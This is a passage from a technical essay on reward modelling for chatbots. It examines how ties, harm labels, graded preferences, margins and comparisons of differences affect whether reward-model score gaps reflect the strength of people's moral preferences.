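| Remove the tie button, and would-be ties split at random | 0.90 |
| Remove the tie button, and raters follow whatever slight difference they perceived | 1.00 |

Discarding is common. Chen and colleagues mention that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models threw out pairs of similar responses before training.

The statistician Roger Davidson (not Marschak's co-author) proposed an alternative in 1970. In his model, the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, and the ratio of wins for A to wins for B is exactly $e^d$. Discarding ties therefore doesn't distort the gap, which is 1.31 for the dinner party. Both models fit the three percentages perfectly, so this pair can't show which gap is right. A developer would need pairs with a range of gaps to tell the models apart, because ties become rare more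 slowly in Davidson's model as the gap grows. His model also has a single tie parameter, and *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that different settings need different values of it.

### When raters have to choose

Most preference datasets have no tie button. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what this does to the gaps if the Rao–Kupper model is true and raters who would have called a tie pick at random. Each response then receives half of the ties. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the resulting choices gives

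$$\hat d=d+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the true gap and $\hat d$ the fitted one. The added term always pulls the gap towards zero, by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$. This limit is 0.22 when $\theta$ is 2, 0.96 when it is 5 and 1.6 when it is 10.

Small gaps shrink by a larger percentage than big ones, so the ratios between gaps change too. If $\theta$ were 5, the gaps of 2 for the white-lie pair and 4 for the medicine pair would come from true gaps of 2.8 and 4.9, making the true medicine gap 1.7 times the white-lie gap instead of twice. With $\theta=2$ the distortion is slight, and the true ratio is 1.9.

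All of this depends on the random split. A rater who perceives a slight difference might call a tie when that option is available and follow the perception when it isn't, in which case the fitted gap has no bias. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that asked people which of two patients should receive a donated kidney, in 15 hypothetical cases. One group could choose to flip a coin and the other had to pick a patient. When people had to pick, 83% of their answers went to the more popular patient. In the group with the coin, counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gave only 77%, and the researchers' statistical test rejected this half-vote reading. If we treat the 15 cases as one pair and assume that people follow their leanings, the Rao–Kupper model predicts 81%, which is closer to the observed 83%. This rough calculation suggests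 that Liu and colleagues' formula overstates the bias in moral data.

Their experiments don't settle the matter. In a simulation with known true gaps, the average error of a reward model trained with ties was 0.02 to 0.04 smaller than that of a Bradley–Terry model. They then applied the correction to Bai and colleagues' data using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. With a very small chatbot, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 53% to 60% at $\theta=5$. But accuracy measures only whether the order is right, and with unlimited data the correction would leave every order unchanged.

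Liu and colleagues say their main limitation is that they had no ties labelled by people. They used two language models to label ties instead. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553. The value that worked best in training, $\theta=5$, implies that equally good responses tie two-thirds of the time and that responses with a score gap of 2 tie 38% of the time. This value therefore looks much too high to describe how the two models used ties.

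At about the same time, Chen and colleagues trained chatbots to translate and summarise. Adding tied pairs worsened ordinary DPO's results but not those of versions based on Rao–Kupper or Davidson. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) later used a similar method in *TODO* and found that it beat DPO even on data without ties, so part of the benefit must come from something other than the information in ties. In all three projects, software decided which pairs were tied, and Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good responses tie half the time. These results show that a tie model can improve a chatbot, but not whether it brings score gaps closer to people's sense of how much worse a response is.

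### Counting tie thresholds

Ties could still do something that plain choices cannot. Let $v_A-v_B$ be the true difference in value, $T$ the noise, and $\delta$ the difference a rater has to perceive before picking a side. The chance of picking A is the logistic function of $(v_A-v_B-\delta)/T$. Comparing this with the Rao–Kupper formula gives

$$d=\frac{v_A-v_B}{T},\qquad \log\theta=\frac{\delta}{T},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{\log\theta}=\frac{v_A-v_B}{\delta}$$

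The noise cancels. Dividing the gap by $\log\theta$ tells us how many tie thresholds fit into the difference, however careless the raters were. Take the earlier example of ending a friendship with an honest conversation or a rumour, and suppose that the true difference is 2.2 and the threshold 1.1:

| | Careful raters ($T=1$) | Skimming raters ($T=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the honest conversation | 75.0% | 63.4% |
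| Call a tie | 21.4% | 20.5% |
| Pick the rumour | 3.6% | 16.1% |
| Score gap | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| $\log\theta$ | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Difference in tie thresholds | 2 | 2 |

This works only if the developer estimates $\theta$ separately wherever the noise might differ, such as for each rater pool or type of prompt. Training with one fixed $\theta$ divides every gap by the same number, so the ratios between gaps don't change.

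A tie button also offers an answer to the objection that an obvious flaw can be trivial. Suppose that without the button, raters pick the better response 98% of the time, whether the other response has a spelling mistake or recommends the adult dose. Both gaps are 4. The developer then adds the button and asks which response is more harmful. For the spelling mistake, 88% call a tie and 12% pick the correctly spelt response. The log-odds of 12% is −2, so $\log\theta$ is 6 and the gap is two-thirds of a threshold. For the dose, 95% still pick the sound advice. The log-odds of 95% is 3, so $\log\theta$ is 1 and the gap is four thresholds, six times as many as for the spelling mistake.

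McElfresh and colleagues found something similar with their kidney patients. When two patients differed only in whether they had three or four alcoholic drinks a week, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most people who could flip a coin did so. They could easily see the difference but didn't think it should decide who got the kidney.

Serious differences are harder to measure this way, because few raters call them ties. With 200 judgements of the medicine pair with the button and 200 without, $\log\theta$ could easily be off by 0.6, and the difference could come out anywhere from under 3 to about 10 thresholds. Adding up smaller differences through intermediate replies would work better. If the threshold is constant, a difference of two thresholds between A and B and three between B and C should add up to five between A and C, even if some of the pairs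 are noisier than others. A developer can therefore use the same data to test whether the threshold is constant within a prompt. They can't test this across prompts, because raters never compare responses to different prompts.

### What a moral tie can mean

The calculation assumes that a tie means "the difference is too small". In a moral comparison, a rater might also call a tie because both responses are appalling, both are fine, they are bad in ways the rater can't compare, or the rater doesn't know enough to judge. In the example of the brother's tax fraud, a rater who is torn between honesty and loyalty may call a tie while believing that a lot is at stake. Such ties raise the estimate of $\log\theta$ and make the difference look small.

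McElfresh and colleagues tested several of these explanations. In a second study, 132 people each made 40 choices between kidney patients. They could flip a coin instead of choosing, and 106 of them did so at least once. The researchers fitted a separate model of each explanation to each person's answers. The model in which people flip when the difference between the patients is small is mathematically the same as Davidson's. It gave the best predictions for 27% of the 106. A model in which people flip when both patients seem deserving did best for 21%, and one in which they flip when neither does was best for 8%. A neural network, which doesn't explain why people flip, did best for 28%. Each model was fitted to only 20 of a person's answers, so the classifications are uncertain for any individual, but small differences clearly don't account for every tie. Ties between chatbot responses may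 reflect small differences somewhat more often, since raters aren't deciding who gets a kidney and have less reason to avoid choosing.

Votes on chatbot answers are less direct evidence for the same conclusion. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three datasets from Chatbot Arena in which 30–40% of votes were draws. Draws were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but hardly more likely when the two chatbots had similar ratings. A draw is therefore poor evidence that two chatbots are equally capable. The two answers may still have been equally good, because a strong and a weak chatbot will both get an easy question right.

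The threshold could also grow in proportion to the seriousness of the case. Equal numbers of thresholds would then represent equal ratios of harm, as on the scales of crime that Ekman studied.

A developer can separate some of these meanings by replacing the single button with several, such as "equally harmful", "both harmless", "can't compare" and "not sure", and leaving the last two out of the estimate of $\log\theta$. People should press the buttons, because language models use tie options unreliably. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models the kidney cases and found that they rarely chose the coin flip. For some models, the rate changed when the option read "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Training smaller models on people's decisions made them choose the option more often, but over 60% of those choices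 were in cases where the people had not chosen it. Tie rates also vary widely between models. GPT-4.1 chose a tie on 4.25% of questions in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), while in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) an older, smaller model chose ties in up to 92% of comparisons under one style of prompt and far fewer under another.

### A zero from harm labels

Ties say nothing about the constant that a Bradley–Terry fit leaves free for every prompt. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, found a way to fix it. Their annotators labelled each response as safe or unsafe, then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness data trained a "cost model", which is a reward model turned upside down, so that a higher score means more harm. For each pair its loss is

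$$-\log\sigma(C_{\text{worse}}-C_{\text{better}})-\log\sigma(s_{\text{worse}}C_{\text{worse}})-\log\sigma(s_{\text{better}}C_{\text{better}})$$

Here $C$ is a response's cost, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $s$ is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as an additional comparison with an imaginary response that lies on the boundary between harmful and harmless and has a cost of zero.

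Suppose the adult dose has a cost of 3 and the sound advice a cost of −1. Adding 6 to both would leave the first term unchanged, but the sound advice would then have a cost of 5 despite its harmless label, and the two label terms together would rise from 0.4 to 5.0. Training therefore favors some constants over others, which gives costs from different prompts a common reference point. If the white lie has a cost of −1 and the adult dose a cost of 3, a developer can conclude that raters would probably call the lie harmless and the dose harmful, which scores from plain comparisons could not show.

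The unit is still log-odds. If labels and comparisons are equally noisy, a cost of 2 means about 88% of raters would call the response harmful, and a cost of 4 means about 98% would. Neither figure measures how harmful those raters think the response is. With only one label per response, regularisation and training length also affect the size of the cost, as they do the size of a score gap.

A cost score of zero marks the point where raters switch from one label to the other, not the absence of harm, so a score of 4 doesn't mean a response is twice as harmful as one that scores 2. The labeling instructions determine where that point lies. Dai and colleagues' raters could call a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and a longer or shorter list would move the point.

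The sizes of the costs still matter in training. Dai and colleagues started from the requirement that no response have a cost above zero, but found this hard to guarantee and limited the average cost instead. If that limit is zero, four responses with a cost of −1 would offset one with a cost of 4.

### Two harmless responses

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the pairwise term has to rank one of two harmless responses as worse, which can push that response's cost into the harmful range. Five responses to a prompt have five labels but form ten pairs, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their example, a very safe response has a cost of −0.9, and a slightly less safe one is always ranked as worse. With five responses, the second response ends up with a cost of about 0.1, which is in the harmful range even though the response is labeled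 harmless.

However, the example counts each response's label once, while Dai and colleagues' loss includes both labels every time a pair appears, so repeating a comparison also repeats the labels. With that loss, the second response gets a cost score of −0.45 however many times the pair appears. More generally, comparisons with responses whose cost scores are below zero cannot by themselves push a response labelled harmless above zero. The objection does hold for a developer who trains on many comparisons per label.

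A milder version of the objection still applies. If raters consistently say that a bread recipe mentioning a sharp knife is more harmful than another recipe, the cost model will learn a gap between the two, in the same unit as the gap between the sound advice and the adult dose, even though the recipes may not differ morally. A "both harmless" button would let raters record that neither recipe is harmful.

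Pandit and colleagues also found errors in practice that can be explained without their counting argument. The Safe RLHF cost model gave an unsafe score to a reply that told a novelist to have the character call a locksmith, apparently because of words connected with lock-picking. In a test on 1,000 responses, it rated only 94 as safe, although human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. By contrast, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared a cost model's scores with people's safety grades in *PKU-SafeRLHF* and found that a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, just where the grading scale placed the boundary. The two groups used different prompts and cost models, so a zero that is well placed on one dataset evidently may not be on another. Anyone relying on the zero should check it against fresh labels from their own data.

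Pandit and colleagues dropped the comparisons and instead trained a classifier on 2,500 labelled responses. Its score estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. They concede that a safe-or-unsafe label doesn't capture degrees of harm.

### Three levels of severity

Ji and colleagues' dataset does record degrees of harm. It contains 265,000 question–answer pairs, and each unsafe pair is labeled minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law. It may hurt individuals badly or do limited damage to a group, and professionals or the government need to step in. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and recovery takes national or international resources.

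These definitions put the levels in order but don't set the distances between them. Numbering the levels 1, 10 and 1,000 would fit the definitions as well as numbering them 1, 2 and 3. Each level also covers a wide range. Advice that poisons one toddler and advice that cheats a whole choir out of its savings could both count as moderate. The definitions combine how many people suffer, how long the effects last and who has to respond, but include no rule for weighing these against each other. The lowest level is also hard to recognise. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on the labels caught only 47% of the minor cases, compared with 85% of the moderate ones and 64% of the severe ones.

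The levels can still help check whether costs rise with severity. To find out whether the step from minor to moderate is as large as the step from moderate to severe, researchers would have to ask people how large each step is.

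## Collecting graded labels and training with margins

A graded preference label records which response is preferred and by how much, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Developers often collect these labels but discard the degree of preference, as Bai and colleagues did when they counted every win equally. Lambert describes this as the most common practice and says that no way of using the degree has become standard. A developer who wants to use it must choose the grades, assign numbers to them and decide where the numbers enter the training loss, and each of these choices can change the score gaps.

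### Which grades to offer

For the Llama 2 chatbots (2023), Meta's annotators picked the better of two replies and then rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The lowest grade combines small differences with uncertainty, as a single tie button does.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, gave annotators seven options for each pair of responses. Annotators could rate either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or mark both as invalid. The team deliberately left out "equally good" to keep annotators from avoiding a choice. Three to five people judged each pair.

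The annotators' agreement was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those three were still far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average label rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Part of this rise is automatic, since keeping the most similar labels would increase agreement even if people had answered at random. The procedure can also hide a minority view. If three annotators call A much better and two call B slightly better, only the three votes for A are kept, and the pair enters the training data with A labeled "much better".

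The same annotators had already rated the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale. Their graded preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences between those ratings, and 93% of the strong preferences were between responses whose ratings differed by 3 or 4. This suggests that people can use grades consistently. But the annotators gave their ratings and preferences in the same task, so they may have kept their preferences in line with their ratings. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so the preferences did capture some differences that the ratings missed.

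It is harder to tell whether a grade measures the size of a difference or the rater's confidence. Llama 2's safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94% of the safety pairs they graded "significantly better" and 55% of those they graded "negligibly better / unsure". People also agreed with one another more often on pairs with clearer differences. Larger differences may be easier to see, or annotators may use the top grade when they feel sure, as Borg's students may have done with their ratios. A developer can distinguish the two by asking "How much more harmful is it?" and "How sure are you?" separately. A spelling mistake, for example, should then get a low grade for harm and a high one for confidence.

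Recent moral datasets are less useful here because they don't contain people's graded comparisons of two responses. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses short descriptions of wrongdoing that people rated one at a time on a five-point scale. A boy who sets traps to kill stray cats scored 3.6, and a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike scored 3.7. These ratings have the same weakness that made a cruel prank look as bad as a war crime, so their differences would be a poor guide to how much worse one act is than another. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) includes forced choices between two people's conduct and grades from −2 (blameworthy) to +2 (praiseworthy), but a language model supplied the grades. The severity levels in Ji and colleagues' dataset also describe one response at a time.

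### Turning grades into numbers

Developers have mostly chosen the number for each grade by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that no model of how people assign grades supports these choices. The table shows some of these choices. "Soft labels" treat a grade as a probability.

| Scheme | Much or significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better |
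|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, small margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Llama 2, large margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3 | 2 | 1 | not offered |
| Soft labels | 95% | 85% | 75% | 65% |

With soft labels, the designer effectively chooses the score gap. A grade of "significantly better" counts as if 95% of raters had picked that response, so the loss is smallest at a gap of log 19, or 2.9. The lower grades give gaps of 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. If the designer had chosen 99% instead of 95%, the top gap would have been 4.6 with the same grades from raters.

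### Subtracting a margin

Llama 2's developers put the number inside the Bradley–Terry loss. A margin $m$ is a number that they subtract from the score gap:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The model must now put the chosen response well ahead to get a low loss. At a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 without a margin but 1.31 with a margin of 3. Developers who have separate ratings can use their difference as the margin. In Lambert's example, responses rated 5 and 2 get a margin of 3.

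To see what this does to the gap, suppose 90% of raters pick A. Without a margin, the best-fitting gap is 2.2. Now suppose that raters on both sides give a grade worth a margin of 1. At a gap of $d$, the average loss is

$$-0.9\log\sigma(d-1)-0.1\log\sigma(-d-1)$$

This is smallest when $0.9\,\sigma(1-d)=0.1\,\sigma(1+d)$, which gives a gap of 3.1. The raters' choices are the same as before, so the extra 0.9 comes from the margin the designer chose. A margin of 3 would raise the gap to 5.1. The gap is also no longer a log-odds. Someone who read 3.1 as one would expect 96% of raters to pick A, but only 90% do.

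Margins change the ratios between gaps too. Suppose all raters use "slightly better" for the white-lie pair and "significantly better" for the medicine pair, whichever response they prefer:

| Margins | White-lie gap | Medicine gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Small (1/3 and 1) | 2.3 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Large (1 and 3) | 2.9 | 7.0 | 2.4 |

The margins add information, since the raters have now told the developer that the medicine difference is larger. But the raters have not said how much larger, and that amount comes from the designer's table.

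Meta compared the two sets of margins with ordinary training. The figures are the percentages of held-out helpfulness pairs that the reward model put in the right order:

| Training | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
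| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Large margins improved accuracy most on clearly separated pairs and slightly reduced it on the most similar ones. They also made scores more extreme, splitting the responses into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. Meta's team warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes and suggested more work on calibration.

Meta later removed the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it helped less as the amount of data grew. That is a good reason to drop it if the goal is to rank responses correctly, but it doesn't show whether margins made the sizes of the gaps more or less accurate.

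Other researchers have kept using margins. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the ordinary loss for treating all pairs alike, however much the two responses differ in quality. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets margins from the reward model's own confidence, which avoids the expense of human grading. Such margins may improve accuracy, but they add no evidence about how much worse people think a response is.

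### Weighting the loss

Wang and colleagues moved the number outside the logarithm:

$$\text{loss}=-m\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

They compare this "scaled" loss to showing the model a strongly graded pair several times. A "much better" label with a weight of 3 has the same effect as three "slightly better" labels in the same direction. If a dataset keeps every rater's label, the loss acts as a weighted vote among the raters.

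Suppose 60% of raters call A much better than B, and 40% call A slightly worse. A plain fit gives a gap of log(60/40), or 0.4. If strong preferences count three times as much as slight ones, A has 180 votes against 40, and the gap rises to log 4.5, or 1.5. The weights can also change which response wins. In the college-admissions example, 80% of users would slightly prefer an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, while 20% badly need the information. The majority still wins by 80 votes to 60 with weights of 3 and 1, but the minority would win by 200 to 80 with weights of 10 and 1. Weighted votes therefore give more influence to people with more at stake, but the designer chooses how much.

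If all the raters of a pair use the same grade, the scaled loss gives the votes for both responses the same weight, so the best-fitting gap doesn't change. The white-lie and medicine gaps in the table above would stay at 2 and 4. In this case the gaps can still be read as log-odds, which they can't be with a margin, but they don't reflect the raters' opinion that one difference is larger.

Things are different when a pair has only one label, because the gap then depends on what stops it from growing. Take the earlier penalty of 0.05 times the square of the gap:

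| Loss | Gap for one "slightly better" label (1) | Gap for one "much better" label (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Scaled | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The designer coded the grades as 1 and 3, but neither method makes the second gap three times the first. A different penalty would give different ratios.

Wang and colleagues tested their models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks. The models trained with the plain loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. On the safety tasks, which compare refusing an unsafe request with complying, the margin-loss model scored highest at 94.6, followed by the scaled-loss model at 93.2 and the plain-loss model at 90.5. A model trained only to predict the separate helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 overall, so graded comparisons had no clear advantage over rating each response. Training that model further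 with the scaled loss raised its score to 93.7.

RewardBench only checks whether the better response scores higher, so these scores contain no information about strength of preference. A model that gave the white-lie pair a gap of 0.1 and the medicine pair a gap of 90 would get full marks on both, and so would a model that swapped the two gaps.

### Learning the cut-points

Afsharrad and colleagues let the data determine the numbers. They extend the idea of a tie threshold by adding more cut-points along the line of score gaps. A rater perceives the gap with some error and reports the grade whose interval it falls into. If $\zeta_k$ is the cut-point at which raters start using grade $k$, then

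$$P(\text{grade } k \text{ or stronger})=\sigma(d-\zeta_k)$$

for a response with a lead of $d$. For example, suppose "slightly better" starts at 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3. A response that leads by 2 will get "much better" from 27% of raters, "better" from 35% and "slightly better" from 20%. Another 11% will call the pair equal, and 8% will prefer the other response. If the lead is 4, 73% will choose "much better".

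Graded labels have an advantage when the difference is grave. When every rater prefers the sound advice to the adult dose, plain choices put no upper limit on the score gap, but grades can still limit it if some raters choose "better" and others "much better".

Graded labels still leave the unit of the scores arbitrary. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every score gap in the training data falls within the interval for its label, multiplying all the scores and cut-points by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty for large cut-points. This multiplication doesn't change the ratio of a gap to a cut-point, so a developer can report that one gap is twice the level at which raters begin to say "much better".

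As with tie thresholds, that ratio measures moral strength only if raters apply the same cut-points to every pair. The model also assumes equal noise for all pairs, so with the example's cut-points, "slightly better" can never receive more than about 24% of the labels. The model therefore could not fit a pair where everyone notices a spelling mistake in one response and 95% of raters call the other slightly better.

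On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the model predicted the exact grade, out of seven levels including "equal", 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. On validation data, the figures were about 55% and 85%. The researchers also took finished models trained with margins, weights or soft labels and fitted cut-points to their score gaps. These predicted the exact grade only 11% to 16% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Yet models trained in these ways scored between 72% and 80% on RewardBench, so a reward model can rank responses fairly well even when its score gaps barely predict how people grade the difference.

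In another test, they shifted some or all of the training labels by one level, and the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. They attribute this to cut-points that adapt to biased labels, but it probably also reflects how little the benchmark depends on grades. With correct labels, their method had the highest RewardBench average in three of six comparisons with the hand-set methods, and a hand-set method had the highest in the other three.

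Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model misordered a RewardBench pair, the average gap in the wrong direction was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. The two models' gaps may not be in the same unit, so the smaller number doesn't by itself show an improvement. The penalty on cut-points may have kept all their model's scores closer together.

### Giving each response a range of ratings

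*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. Response A might have a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8. The predicted chance that A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn using A's probabilities is higher than one drawn using B's. To get a single score, the researchers average the ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

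A set of ratings can show uncertainty or disagreement that is lost in their average. A joke equally likely to be rated 2 or 8 has the same average as one always rated 5, but people might need to look more closely at the first.

The ratings are no better than Bradley–Terry scores at measuring strength of preference, because training on choices uses only the order of the ratings. Suppose three responses are rated 3, 5 and 9 with certainty. Relabeling the 9 as 100 would leave every predicted choice unchanged but increase the gap between the top two responses from 4 to 95. The ratings from 1 to 9 look evenly spaced only because the researchers chose to number them that way.

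They then added labels of "bad", "normal" and "good", which train the model to put its probabilities on 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. This gives responses to different prompts shared reference points, much as harmful-or-harmless labels do. The error in the model's confidence on RewardBench fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. On role-playing conversations, the version with quality labels ordered 72.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.0% for a Bradley–Terry model with margins.

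But the method also pushes ratings towards the ends of each region. When the researchers scored 100 very good and 100 very bad responses, the ratings clustered in the top and bottom regions. A developer could use such scores to find bad responses, but the scores would be a poor measure of how bad each response is, because the regions have equal widths by design and the training spreads the ratings apart.

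### Asking which difference is bigger

Raters can compare two differences without grades, as Suppes and Winet proposed. For example, they could say whether the gap between the better and worse responses is larger in the white-lie pair or the medicine pair.

Each answer gives an inequality between two gaps, such as

$$r(A)-r(B)>r(C)-r(D)$$

Enough inequalities can determine the spacing of the responses. If A is the best of three responses and C the worst, we can give them values of 1 and 0. If raters say that the step from A to B is bigger than the step from B to C, B must lie below 0.5. Now suppose there is a fourth response, D, between A and B. If raters say that the step from A to D is smaller than the step from D to C, D must lie above 0.5. If they also say that the step from D to B is smaller than the step from B to C, D must be less than twice B. B must therefore lie above 0.25, which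 halves its range of possible values.

If the developer had a large supply of replies, these questions could replace choice frequencies in the earlier midpoint test of "twice as much". Raters would say directly whether a paracetamol answer lies halfway between the sound advice and the adult dose, and whether each half equals the white-lie difference. The developer would still need repeated answers because raters can make mistakes, but would no longer use the noise in their choices as the unit of measurement.

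The catch is that people's answers may not fit any scale. Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, explains that exact ratios require either equally spaced options or a very rich set of them. The answers must also combine consistently. Suppose a user has found a wallet, and a chatbot could advise four things:

- A: return it untouched
- B: take the cash and return the rest
- C: keep everything
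- D: keep everything and deny finding it

Suppose a rater thinks the drop from A to B is the biggest, followed by B to C and then C to D. Any scores that fit these answers must make the drop from A to C bigger than the drop from B to D, since both include the drop from B to C and A to B is bigger than C to D. If the rater says the opposite, no set of scores can reproduce all the answers.

Gerasimou considers such orderings reasonable and thinks it unrealistic to assume that people can tell how many times stronger one preference is than another. Gerasimou instead proposes attaching a number to each pair of options, with only the order of those numbers having meaning. On this view, raters could truthfully say that one moral difference is bigger than another, but calling it "twice as big" would be meaningless. A developer can test for this by checking whether raters' answers about differences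 combine consistently. If they fail to more often than ordinary mistakes would explain, there is no interval scale for a reward model to learn.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, turned these questions into a training method. They connect it to MACBETH, an older technique in decision analysis that builds value scales from verbal comparisons of differences. When a labeller judges one preference to be stronger than another, the model's current gap for the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger pair:

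$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma(d_{\text{stronger}}-d_{\text{weaker}})$$

Training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number at each step, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The loss also keeps falling as the stronger gap grows, and the researchers found that the margins could grow large enough to make training unstable. They capped the margin, so this method also relies on a hand-picked number.

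They applied it to direct preference optimization, where the chatbot's own probabilities imply a score for each response. The data came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which language models had scored the responses, so the "true" difference for each pair was a difference between those scores. In one version, they picked pairs to compare at random, which made strong preferences more common in the training data. In the other, each preference appeared equally often as the stronger one. The results for a small Llama model were:

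| Training | Pairs in the right order | Correlation of gaps with true differences | Correlation of their rank orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| True differences as margins | 71.9% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Comparisons of differences, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Comparisons of differences, balanced | 80.0% | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The balanced version ordered pairs far more accurately than the others, but its gaps correlated least with the true differences. Chittepu and colleagues explain that it classified more weak preferences correctly at the expense of strong ones. A developer who chose the most accurate model here would therefore have chosen the one with the least trustworthy gap sizes. Even the best correlation, 0.36, means the gaps accounted for only about 13% of the variation in the true differences.

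In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the differences directly, using 5,000 preferences. The correlation with the true differences rose from 0.12 without a margin to 0.14, while the scaled loss, which had access to the original scores, reached 0.15. The method was much better at improving the chatbot's answers. Another reward model scored these answers higher than those of the chatbot trained without margins 62% of the time, compared with 57% when the true differences served as margins.

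No people compared differences in these experiments, and the data measured general quality rather than harm. Sjöberg's participants rated the differences between immoral actions fairly consistently, so moral comparisons of this kind are probably feasible. They would be harder with chatbot responses, because a rater would have to keep two prompts and four replies in mind. A developer could start with short replies and repeat some questions with the pairs in reverse order.

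## Testing the gaps against direct measures of strength

A developer can test whether a gap of 4 means twice the moral difference of a gap of 2 by asking people how much morally worse one response in each pair is than the other, then comparing their answers with the gaps. Developers more often report accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response scores higher. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can't be used to test what the size of a gap means.

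### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose the tactful thank-you note scores 1, the white lie −1, the sound paracetamol advice 3 and the adult dose −1. Replacing every score $r$ with $e^r$ changes the gaps from 2 and 4 to 2.4 and 19.7. The medicine gap grows from twice the white-lie gap to more than eight times it, but accuracy is unchanged because the better response still scores higher in both pairs. The same is true of any other transformation that keeps higher scores higher. Calibration does depend on the sizes of the gaps, but it is tested against how often each response is chosen, not against direct measures of strength.

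Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to gap size in real training. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained Bradley–Terry reward models on Bai and colleagues' data after swapping the winner and loser in some of the pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap halved when 16% of the labels were swapped in a small model, and when 33% were swapped in a larger one. Label errors can also change the ratios between gaps. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, choice frequencies of 88% and 98% become 80% and 89%, and the best-fitting gaps fall from 2 and 4 to 1.4 and 2.0.

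Moral datasets often have the same limitation. *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of moral tasks for language models. In its utilitarianism task, a model scores how pleasant each scenario would be. Workers wrote about 23,000 pairs of scenarios and ranked them from the viewpoint of a typical American, and the team discarded pairs on which other workers substantially disagreed. One pair compares eating a sour apple with eating a laundry-detergent pod. Another compares learning on your birthday that you have cancer with learning it on your wedding day. A model gets the same credit for ordering either pair correctly, although the difference in the first pair is probably much larger.

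Hendrycks and colleagues didn't ask models to predict numerical ratings because the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, and because workers would struggle to separate similarly good scenarios on a coarse scale. A test could still compare ratios between differences, since these depend on neither the zero nor the unit. Workers could also record small differences more easily if they were asked about the difference within a pair instead of rating each scenario alone.

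### Asking what an improvement is worth

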